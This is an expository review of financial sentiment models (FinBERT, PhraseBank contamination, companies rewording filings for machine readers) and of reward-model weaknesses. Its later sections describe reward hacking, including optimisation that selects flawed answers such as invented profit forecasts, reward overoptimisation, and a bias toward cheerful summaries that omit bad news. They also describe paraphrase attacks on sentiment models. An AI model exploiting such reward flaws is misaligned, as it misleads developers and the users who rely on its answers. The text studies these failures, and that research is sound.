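Araci continued BERT's pretraining on 46,143 Reuters articles, about 29 million words in total, before fine-tuning it on 3,101 PhraseBank sentences. The extra pretraining made little difference. On the full PhraseBank, the model was 86% accurate, compared with 85% for plain BERT with the same fine-tuning. On the unanimous sentences, plain BERT already reached 96%. Araci thinks there was probably little room left for improvement.

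Fine-tuning mattered much more. When Araci trained only the final classification layer, accuracy was 52%, lower than always answering "neutral" would achieve. Also training the last of BERT's 12 main layers raised accuracy to 81%.

Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) gave the name *FinBERT* to a different model. They collected 4.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from company reports, earnings calls and analyst reports, while the original BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words. They made one version by continuing BERT's pretraining on this text, and another by pretraining from scratch with a new vocabulary of word pieces drawn from financial documents. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, for the versions that ignore capitalization.

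| Dataset | Plain BERT | Continued from BERT | From scratch, financial vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 83.5% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Analyst reports | 85.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| FiQA (headlines and social media posts) | 73.0% | 79.6% | 84.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from pretraining on financial text and that the vocabulary adds little, except on FiQA. The comparison does not fully isolate the vocabulary's effect, because the models that used it were also trained from scratch and for four times as many steps.

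Financial pretraining improved results on the PhraseBank by about one point in Araci's study and 3.5 points in the study by Yang and colleagues. Yang's team used well over a hundred times as much text, which may explain the difference. But fine-tuning had a similar effect, raising Araci's accuracy from 83% to 86% when he unfroze the model's layers gradually and adjusted the learning rate. A difference of three points between two published models is therefore weak evidence that one has learned more about finance.

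### Which models had already trained on the test

Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, tested five models on the PhraseBank and then used them to predict share prices. The "disputed" column below is calculated from the two columns to its left and covers the sentences on which at least one annotator disagreed.

| Model | All sentences (4,846) | Unanimous (2,264) | Disputed (2,582) | Share-price direction (192 cases) |
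|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 59% | 61% | 58% | 48% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 67% | 56% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 92% | 70% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 92% | 70% | 36% |
| FinBERT | 89% | 97% | 82% | 36% |
| FinGPT | 92% | 99% | 86% | 38% |

RoBERTa's low score is weak evidence about RoBERTa models in general. Karaoglu and Gowda used a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that was trained to judge whether one statement follows from another and had no training in financial sentiment. They do not specify which version. For each sentence, it judged whether "The implication of this statement is bullish" followed, and then the same for "bearish" and "neutral". Bisharat and Hean tested a larger RoBERTa that its developer had fine-tuned on the PhraseBank itself, and it classified 99.9% of the unanimous sentences correctly.

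FinBERT also had an advantage. Karaoglu and Gowda cite Araci's model, and the public version was fine-tuned on the PhraseBank, as Aigner (2026) notes in *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine*. If its training set was the one Araci describes, it included about 64% of the test sentences with their labels. On sentences held out from training, Araci measured 86% accuracy for the full set, against 89% here, and 97% for the unanimous sentences, the same as here. The overlap therefore seems to have raised FinBERT's accuracy by about three points, with all of the gain on disputed sentences.

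FinGPT is a general language model adapted to finance by training a small number of additional parameters on financial news. It scored 86% on disputed sentences, where individual annotators agreed with the majority on only about three-quarters of their labels, judging by the published agreement levels. A model can predict the majority label better than individual annotators do, because a vote evens out personal quirks. But we would also expect a high score from a model that had trained on the PhraseBank labels, and Karaoglu and Gowda do not state whether FinGPT's training data included them.

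### Whether specialised models still lead

General models soon caught up with finance-trained ones. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the PhraseBank. Without examples in the prompt, it was 83% accurate on the full range of sentences and 96% on those where all annotators agreed. Five labeled examples raised these figures to 86% and 97%, the same as FinBERT's.

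They also quote results for BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Given five examples, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.51, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4. Three general models of BloombergGPT's generation scored between 0.45 and 0.50. Financial training therefore gave it a slight lead over its contemporaries, but newer general models soon surpassed it.

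A BERT model fine-tuned on headlines about commodities outperformed GPT-4 at sorting such headlines into categories such as "price up", with an F1 score of 95% against 86%. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the labels follow conventions that a short prompt does not fully convey.

Bisharat and Hean provide the fairest recent comparison because they include a finance model that was not trained on the PhraseBank. That model, FinBERT-Tone, is a version of Yang and colleagues' model fine-tuned on analyst reports. It labelled 91.7% of the unanimous sentences correctly. Qwen 2.5, a small general model with three billion parameters, reached 92.1%, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.6%. Qwen's score did not differ significantly from either of the others. Anthropic and its competitors have since released stronger models, but the unanimous sentences leave little room for higher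 scores.

Specialised models still have the highest scores on the PhraseBank, but some of the leading models were trained on it. Among the general models, Qwen, Claude, Llama and Mistral all did worst on positive sentences. This suggests that they interpret the sentences correctly but separate positive from neutral differently from the Aalto annotators. The PhraseBank has been public for over a decade, so some of its labels may also have been in the general models' pretraining data.

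### What a sentiment label stands for

Where to draw that line depends on what the label is meant to measure. Suppose a company announces that it is closing a factory that has lost money for years. Most readers would get a bad impression, because people will lose their jobs. An investor might infer that profits will improve. The share price might not move, because newspapers had reported the plan a month earlier. The correct label is "negative" if it measures a reader's impression, "positive" if it measures an investor's inference, and "neutral" if it measures the market's response.

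VADER's word scores come from people's impressions of individual words, whereas the PhraseBank's annotators inferred from a single sentence what the news meant for an investor. Part of VADER's poor result comes from this difference, which a better list of everyday words would not remove. The meaning for an investor can also be ambiguous. Malo and colleagues mention news that one company must pay another after a court case, which is good for one and bad for the other. They also point out that companies usually describe acquisitions in cheerful terms, while analysts are sceptical until they know more.

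Kirtac and Germano find no agreed definition of financial sentiment in the literature. Some studies use the word for investors' optimism or pessimism, and others for a bias that distorts investors' decisions. Researchers also measure sentiment through surveys and trading data, without analysing any text. Two "sentiment indices" can therefore conflict even if both measure what their makers intended.

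This suggests that LLM judges have the same problem. A developer who asks a judge whether a company summary is good could be asking whether it reads well, whether an analyst would agree with it, or whether investors who rely on it will make better decisions. If the judge agreed closely with labels for one of these, that would not show that it can predict the others.

### From sentences to share prices

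Karaoglu and Gowda's second experiment tested whether the models could predict the market's response. For each company and start date, their program predicted whether the share price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next one to 31 days. It counted a price as roughly level if it changed by less than half the stock's typical movement over a period of that length. To make each prediction, the program collected news articles from before the start date and removed irrelevant ones. A model scored each remaining article, and the program combined the scores, giving more weight to recent articles and to events likely to affect prices within the chosen period.

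All five models scored below the 48% that a program would get by always predicting "roughly level". FinGPT had been right on 92% of the PhraseBank's sentences, but it correctly predicted only 38% of the price movements. RoBERTa, which had scored 61% on the PhraseBank, did about as well. FinBERT, FinGPT, Llama and Mistral each predicted only one of the 38 price falls. RoBERTa predicted nine, but it was the only model whose decision thresholds Karaoglu and Gowda had tuned on other companies' share prices.

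The experiment was small. Its 192 test cases cover eight companies and four start dates, with six overlapping periods for each combination, so it has at most 32 independent starting points. All the articles came from the free version of one news service.

Even so, the link between sentiment and share prices is likely to be weak. Prices already reflect what investors expect. If a company reports a 10% rise in profit when analysts had predicted 15%, a sentence reporting that rise is positive under the PhraseBank's rules, but the share price will probably fall. The sentence does not contain the forecast, so no model can recover it from the words alone. News about interest rates or the wider economy can also move a share price, regardless of the sentiment in articles about the company.

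Bisharat and Hean tested this link with 221 earnings announcements from 15 large US companies. They compared each press release's sentiment score with the earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. Several models' scores rose with the surprise, most clearly when companies had beaten or missed the forecasts by a wide margin. No scores from the 12 original tools or Claude Opus 4.5 had a significant correlation with the next day's share return.

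This does not rule out a weak relationship with returns. With 221 announcements, a correlation must exceed about 0.13 to be statistically significant, and Loughran and McDonald's correlation between negative words and returns was only −0.021. Bisharat and Hean may also have missed some reactions because they measured returns from the close of trading on the announcement day. Companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Walmart usually report before the market opens, so investors have had a full trading day to react by then.

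Kirtac and Germano report more encouraging results from their earlier research, in which a trading strategy based on language models' sentiment scores performed strongly. The findings are compatible because a fund that makes thousands of trades can profit from a signal that is right only slightly more often than chance, as long as trading costs are low. The same signal would be of little use to someone trying to predict one company's share price next week.

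## How texts change once their authors know the measure

The tests described so far treat texts as fixed, but companies write their annual reports partly to influence investors. If they know that investors' software counts certain words, they can stop using those words. Loughran and McDonald expected companies to avoid negative language in any document that investors use to value them, which is partly why they preferred a long word list.

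Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that after the finance list came out in 2011, companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads cut their use of its negative words relative to other companies.

### Downloads as a sign of machine readers

Investors do not disclose which filings their software reads, so Cao and colleagues estimated this from the SEC's download logs. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, and they added the web crawlers that the logs identify. For each company, they averaged the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters and took the logarithm. This number depends only on earlier filings, so the wording of a new filing cannot affect it.

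Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Companies with more machine downloads also made their filings easier for software to process, for example by marking tables with standard tags. Downloads by people were not related to formatting. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, or almost six times as many, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

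The measure is still rough. Tim Loughran told Quartz that many of the downloaders are programmers looking for text to train their algorithms on. The 20 investment firms with the most machine downloads, led by the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, made about 2.5 million between 2004 and 2016. That is under 2% of the total for 2016 alone, although other investors may have obtained filings through data vendors.

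### What happened after 2011

Cao and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. This method compares the change in one group after an event with the change in another group over the same period. Here the comparison was between companies with many machine downloads and companies with few, before and after 2011. Their regression has the form

negative share = b × (downloads × after 2011) + c × downloads + controls + company effect + year effect + error.

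The company effect accounts for companies that always write gloomily, and the year effect for events such as the 2008 financial crisis that affected all companies. The controls include size, profitability, recent stock returns and downloads by people. The main coefficient, b, measures how the relationship between machine downloads and negative words changed after 2011.

The table shows estimates from about 158,500 filings between 2004 and 2016, excluding 2011. The last column converts each estimate into a number of words for a 20,000-word report from a company whose machine downloads are one standard deviation higher.

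| Measure | Estimate of b | t-statistic | Change in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance list, negative | −0.050 | −4.99 | 18 fewer |
| Harvard list, negative | +0.029 | 2.65 | 10 more |
| Finance minus Harvard | −0.079 | −8.94 | 28 fewer |

At the average rate, a report of this length contains about 325 negative words from the finance list, so the reduction is about 5%. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers replaced some of these words with synonyms from the Harvard list, which would explain why the Harvard count rose.

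The paper also compares the third of filings with the highest expected machine downloads to the third with the lowest. The gap between the finance and Harvard measures moved similarly in both groups until 2010, then fell further in the group with higher expected downloads. The similar movement before 2010 matters because a difference-in-differences estimate is credible only if the groups would have continued to move together without the event.

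Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words about litigation, words expressing uncertainty, and "modal" words such as "must" and "possibly". After 2011, companies whose filings were heavily downloaded cut back on all of these, as well as on negative words, relative to other companies.

### Other explanations for the fall

Companies may have written less about bad news because they had less of it. The years before 2011 include the financial crisis, and the year effects remove only the part of the recovery that all companies shared. If companies whose filings were heavily downloaded recovered faster, their use of negative words would have fallen faster even if they weren't avoiding those words.

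The Harvard list is a weaker control than it appears for ruling out a real improvement in companies' fortunes. Its count did not fall, but most of that count consists of words like "tax", which are not negative in finance. A real improvement could remove "misstatement" from a company's report and leave "tax" in it.

The words whose use fell most across all companies included "restatement", "restructuring", "misstatement", "declined" and "late". Their frequency fell by 10% to 35%. Some of them name specific events, which may have become rarer. Cao and colleagues therefore controlled for bankruptcies, forced departures of chief executives, and misstatements that led to SEC enforcement. The estimated gap between the lists barely changed, from −0.079 to −0.078. But these controls cover only severe events, not an ordinary restructuring.

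The 2011 publication date is also an imprecise cutoff, because a draft of Loughran and McDonald's study had been public since 2009 and some companies may have reacted to it before 2011. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in a rule requiring companies to file financial statements in a machine-readable format. This could have made managers think about machine readers whether or not they had heard of the finance list.

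Direct accounts show that at least some companies deliberately adjust their wording. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. According to Quartz, executives at a Canadian insurer said they used IBM's Watson software to check the sentiment of their language. Together with the parallel trends before 2011, these accounts make avoidance a likely cause of the fall, though it is harder to say how much of the 5% it explains.

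### Which companies reacted most

Cao and colleagues describe the company's decision with a mathematical model. In simplified form, suppose a company makes its measured tone more positive by an amount *a*, and the share price rises by *s* × *a* as a result. Let *k* be the value the company places on a higher share price, and let *c* × *a*² be the cost in lawsuits and lost reputation. The company then chooses *a* to maximise

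k × s × a − c × a², which gives a = (k × s) ÷ (2 × c).

The optimal adjustment is above zero whenever the price responds to tone, because the first small adjustment carries almost no penalty. Companies should adjust more if they have many machine readers (a higher *s*) or need to raise money (a higher *k*), and less if they are likely to be sued (a higher *c*). The model assumes that investors do not fully correct for the adjustment.

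Both differences were in the expected directions. The reduction, measured by the gap between the two lists, was about a third larger among the quarter of companies that most needed outside financing than among the rest. It was 40% smaller in the quarter with the highest litigation risk. The evidence is weak for the financing difference (p = 0.071) and somewhat firmer for the litigation difference (p = 0.027), but both p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

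Differences in how much companies cut negative words matter more to investors than the average fall. If every company's proportion of negative words fell by the same amount, the ranking of companies by tone would stay the same. But when companies adjust by different amounts, a low count of negative words may indicate either a healthy business or one about to issue shares. The error is then systematic, because it depends on the company's incentives.

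### The release of BERT and the tone of voice on earnings calls

Cao and colleagues also studied a second event, Google's release of BERT in 2018. The public download logs ended in 2017, so they instead inferred the presence of machine readers from the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and from the supply of people with IT degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. They measured tone as the proportion of sentences in the management discussion that Yang and colleagues' version of FinBERT labelled negative.

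After 2018, this proportion fell more at companies with higher values on either measure (t = −2.13 for ownership and −3.61 for the supply of IT graduates). When Cao and colleagues added the section of the report that describes the business, the t-statistic for ownership weakened to −1.92.

This evidence is weaker than the 2011 comparison. The data end in 2019, so they cover only one year after the event. Yang and colleagues did not release their FinBERT until 2020, so companies could not have tested drafts on it. BERT also has no list of words to avoid. Managers may have been writing for language models in general, or they may have adopted a more positive style for other reasons.

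Cao and colleagues also analysed about 43,000 recordings of earnings calls with software that rates emotion in speech. Managers of companies with more machine downloads sounded more positive, even after accounting for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. This test had no before-and-after comparison, so it cannot show that the managers were responding to software.

### Listed words that became less negative

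A company can weaken a count by avoiding a word or by keeping the word and surrounding it with reassuring language. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied the second method in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* by measuring how the contexts of the finance list's words changed over time.

They used word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers (here 300) learned from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate word2vec model for each year and each kind of text, and gave every negative word an intensity score:

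intensity = similarity to the average negative word − similarity to the average positive word.

If "loss" appeared more and more often in the same contexts as "improved" and "gains", its score would fall, even if companies used it as often as before.

Between 1997 and 2018, the listed negative words lost intensity in annual reports compared with financial news and, from 2003, when the data begin, with managers' answers on earnings calls. The positive words showed no such difference. Managers have months to polish an annual report but must answer analysts' questions on the spot, and journalists have little reason to soften bad news, so the pattern is consistent with managers choosing their words deliberately in annual reports.

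It is less clear whether the finance list caused the change. Zheng and colleagues found lower intensity in annual reports after 2011, but they also found it after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened disclosure rules and the list did not yet exist. Each test compares average intensity before and after a date, so a steady decline over the whole period would produce both results, even without a sudden drop in either year.

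The share of listed negative words in annual reports also rose by 85% between 1997 and 2018, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to growing concern about lawsuits. This is compatible with the findings of Cao and colleagues, who compared companies with each other. A company whose reports are heavily downloaded can use more negative words than it once did and still use fewer than it would have without machine readers. The share of sentences containing both positive and negative words from the list roughly doubled, which may explain why the negative words lost some of their force.

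This drift is a form of concept shift. The same count of negative words no longer indicates the same thing about a company, so a researcher who validated the list on reports from the 1990s cannot assume the result still holds.

In the management discussions, the full set of listed negative words was not significantly related to returns around the filing date. Zheng and colleagues then kept only the top third of the words by intensity each year. A one-standard-deviation increase in these words was associated with a return 0.16 percentage points lower. But the gain from updating was modest. On complete annual reports over the whole period, the high-intensity words were significant only at the 10% level.

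Cao and colleagues likewise found that the list predicted returns less well after 2011. Avoidance could be the reason, but predictive signals often weaken after publication because investors start trading on them. García and colleagues, who also found a weaker relationship, suggested that earnings calls had made annual reports less important. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using returns alone.

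### Training a model against a reward model

A model that reads whole sentences is also vulnerable to changes in wording. Leippold and Turetken (2024) found in *Battle of Transformers* that paraphrasing could change the labels given by FinBERT and FinGPT. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen reports that paraphrasing cut FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% on the dataset used to fine-tune the model.

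None of these studies examined reward models, but the same mechanism should apply to them. As a developer trains a language model to earn high scores, its answers gradually become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Training therefore causes response shift even if users keep asking the same questions.

Stronger optimisation makes rare errors more important. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw, such as an invented but very precise profit forecast, that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. A developer who checks 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one flawed answer. If a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will pick a flawed one about 0.4% of the time when choosing from four answers, and about 63% of the time when choosing from 1,000. The reward model's accuracy on random answers is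 the same in both cases.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

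### Differences between companies and training

The comparison between companies and trained models has limits. A manager who avoids "restatement" has to know, or at least suspect, that software counts the word, so an investment firm might protect its word list by keeping it secret. Secrecy cannot protect a reward model, because training uses its scores directly. A habit that exploits the reward model can emerge without any knowledge of how it scores text, and without anyone intending it.

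Companies also have a legal duty to disclose a restatement, whatever they call it, and can be sued over a misleading report. Developers often add a penalty during training that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. This penalty resembles the cost *c* in the model above. But unlike a lawsuit, which punishes a company for misleading investors, it discourages any unusual answer, including an unusually good one.

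Companies also have less room for trial and error than a model in training. A company files one annual and three quarterly reports a year and gets only vague feedback on its choice of words. A training run can score millions of answers and adjust the model after every batch. The 5% reduction that Cao and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how far training could push a model's answers.

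## A reward model tested on translated and altered text

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues measured how unfamiliar text affects a reward model's accuracy and calibration. They changed the prompts and the answers separately, so their results are a useful baseline for later work.

### Translated prompts and summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chat assistant project. The model has 435 million parameters and is based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Its task was to pick the better of two summaries of the same text, such as a post asking whether a relationship could be saved. It had learned this task from English examples labeled with people's choices. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged the results over the three languages.

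| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy. The sum is correct only if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, which is an assumption.

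An accuracy of 72.3% may look poor, but people also disagree about summaries. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that human raters often agree less than 77% of the time on tasks like this one. Guessing would give 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. The language made little difference, with accuracy ranging from 65.2% for German summaries to 66.4% for Spanish ones. (A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from the translation test.)

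When the summaries were in another language, the model's accuracy fell by almost seven points but its confidence hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only confidence would have noticed very little. Translating only the prompts lowered confidence by about six points and accuracy by two, so the ECE improved despite the slightly lower accuracy.

### Confidence under mild and extreme changes

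LeVine and colleagues also altered the English text word by word. With a set probability, their program inserted a random word, deleted a word or replaced one. At a probability of 25%, the end of one sentence became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They ran the experiment ten times with different random changes.

When the program changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the ECE rose. When it changed most of the words, confidence dropped too, and the ECE was lower than on the original text. Changes to the prompts had much less effect on accuracy, confidence or calibration.

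The experiment does not establish why this happens, but a possible explanation is that confidence is calculated only from the gap between the two scores. A summary with a few altered words keeps many of the features that affect its score, such as length and level of detail, so the gap can stay wide. But the words that made one summary better may be gone, and the gap may now favour the wrong summary. Once most of the words are random, both summaries look equally bad and get similar scores. Confidence and accuracy then both approach 50%, so the model is well calibrated even though its choices are little better than chance.

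This makes nearly familiar text more dangerous than gibberish. In the earlier example, a company sends every judgment below 80% confidence to a human expert, who would see almost all the judgments of gibberish. When the summaries are translated, the model is wrong about a third of the time, but its average confidence is about 86%, so many of its judgments would probably go unchecked.

The translation results resembled those for English text with about 15% of its words altered. Financial English may affect a reward model trained on everyday chat to a similar degree, since an annual report consists mostly of ordinary words, some of which have a special meaning. This is an inference, as LeVine and colleagues left changes of subject for future work.

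*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models under a more natural kind of shift. It compares their scores with the actual chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The scores were too high on average, and the overestimate grew when weaker language models wrote the solutions or when the problems came from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling typically failed to fix the calibration on AIME problems.

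### Limits of the experiment

LeVine and colleagues tested one small model on one task, and they state that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift. Heavy alteration can also make the labels unreliable. People chose between the original summaries, and if the program deletes the sentence that made one of them better, the other may now be the better summary. Some of the model's apparent errors could therefore be correct judgments. Translation does less damage, but a translation program can also introduce mistakes or obscure a difference in quality.

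Leading reward models have this weakness too, not only small or old ones. *reWordBench* (2025) tests them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after making changes that should not affect which answer is better, and finds all of them brittle. Some of the changes were paraphrases written by a language model. The researchers checked these by hand only on a small scale, so a few may have altered the meaning.

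### How much reward models use the prompt

The small effect of unfamiliar prompts has a possible explanation in how reward models compare answers. Suppose we divide the score for prompt *x* and answer *y* into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

Here *a* depends only on the prompt, *b* only on the answer, and *c* on how well the answer fits the prompt. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so *a* cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The prompt can then affect the choice only through *c*, but an unfamiliar answer can distort both *b* and *c*.

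Even completely random prompts reduced the model's accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This suggests that the model relied mostly on *b*, the qualities of the summaries themselves. That is a poor way to grade summaries, because checking their accuracy requires the original text. A summary that reports a company's loss as a profit may read just as well as a correct one.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests more directly whether current reward models use the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one example, the answers define armed robbery. A prompt about preparing legal documents calls for the terse, formal definition, while a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the casual explanation. The reward model chooses among the same four answers for each prompt, so a model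 that ignored the prompt would always choose the same answer and be right 25% of the time.

The table shows two of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four answers identically for three wordings of the same prompt.

| Model | Right answer of two | Right answer of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
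| Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |

The highest score for choosing among four answers was 49.27%. The best models therefore use the prompt but still choose the wrong answer about half the time. The much larger Qwen model was no more accurate than the trained reward model, and its rankings changed far more often when the prompt was reworded.

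Some of the lower scores are partly due to the scoring method. When Zhou and Li asked a model to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, a tie for first place counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 9.6% of the time under this method, below the 25% expected from guessing.

*RMGAP* covers preferences about style, such as formality and technical detail, and does not test specialist subjects. For the mathematics and coding tasks, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct, so the low scores do not show that reward models fail to recognise wrong answers. The benchmark is entirely in English, and language models wrote both the final prompts and the answers. Zhou and Li tested only open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

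### Reward models implied by direct preference optimization

Some developers train a language model on people's choices without building a separate reward model. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A model trained this way also implies a score for any answer:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The score is positive if training made the answer more likely. Developers can use the score to label new pairs of answers for further training.

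Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implied reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. They trained both kinds from the same three language models on the same data. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have found no reason to prefer either kind. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. They reported that the implied models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

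They also tested the two kinds of shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained the models to judge summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label data for two more rounds of training a small language model. Before these rounds, the language model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. This rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implied one. Zhou and Li found a similar gap in accuracy between two versions of Tulu 3, an open language model. The explicit version chose the better of two answers 62.7% of the time, and the DPO version did so 55.4% of the time.

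In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to how each kind of reward model calculates its score. An explicit model derives the score from its internal representation of the whole answer, and two sentences with the same meaning often have similar representations. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the exact words. If training raises its score for "profits fell sharply", the score for "earnings dropped steeply" may stay the same or fall.

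Another proposed explanation was that implied models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implied model learned to judge routes without learning to write them. It distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not produce a single valid route.

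Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model on general chat data, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The implied models were less accurate than the explicit ones when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but they did as well or better on mathematics and programming tasks. A reward model's accuracy on new wording is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new subject. This makes the translation results from LeVine and colleagues weak evidence about finance, where both the wording and the subject change.

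### Scores that mean different things for different prompts

Balashankar and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores can be hard to compare between prompts, even familiar ones. They used a reward model trained on preferences for helpful chat answers to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then compared each answer's score with its rank among the answers to the same prompt. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same score could mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another.

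They call this miscalibration, whereas LeVine and colleagues use the word for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Bradley–Terry training allows such variation because it uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A developer who keeps every answer that scores above 5 could therefore keep almost all answers about travel and reject almost all answers about bonds, even if the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly.

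Balashankar and colleagues sample answers to each prompt from the language model, then replace an answer's reward score with the share of those samples that score lower. An answer that scores higher than 80 of 100 samples gets 0.8. With 100 samples, their error formula puts all the estimated shares within about 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability. The method needs no human labels, but it keeps the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes. It also measures only relative quality. If all of a language model's answers about bonds are wrong, the best of them will still get a score close to 1.

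### Higher scores for a positive tone

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, investigated which features of an answer raise its score. They used OpenAssistant reward models based on DeBERTa, like the one LeVine and colleagues tested, and 160,800 pairs of chat answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression:

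score = prompt effect + sum of (β × feature) + error.

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. On a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81. Positive sentiment was also among the five features that raised scores most.

This correlation does not prove that the reward model favours a positive tone, because cheerful answers may also be better in ways the labels missed. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people's choices fell from 74% to 71%, and among the features they examined, only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13%. When the rejected answer became more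 positive, they rose by 12%. (The paper's text refers to the preferred answer in both cases, but the second coefficient is the one for rejected answers.)

These effects are small. If the chance of a switch were otherwise 10%, a 13% increase in the odds would raise it to about 11%. The human labels were also noisy. On the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time.

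Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that the effect of a word's sentiment on its score depends on the question. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. The scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. When they asked a negative question instead, the pattern reversed.

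One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to words including "killers", "massacres" and "pathologist". It seems to have scored "pathologist", a medical profession, by the word's unpleasant associations, which resembles the Harvard list's mistake with "cancer" in pharmaceutical reports. The models also overvalued common words, which could disadvantage specialist terms. However, a model's scores for one-word answers may be a poor guide to how it scores whole paragraphs.

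These results suggest two ways a reward model could undervalue correct but gloomy financial text. It could treat a neutral term such as "liability" as bad news, or it could identify bad news correctly but lower the score because of it. Training on financial vocabulary might fix the first problem without affecting the second. If two summaries of an annual report would otherwise score about the same, even a small bonus for positive tone could put the one that omits bad news ahead. Asking specifically about risks in the prompt might reduce or reverse the bonus.

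None of these studies used financial text, so this inference is untested. A direct test would need pairs of company summaries in which experts prefer the more accurate one, with the gloomier summary preferred in some pairs and the more cheerful one in others. A reward model biased towards a positive tone would make more mistakes on the pairs where experts prefer the gloomier summary.

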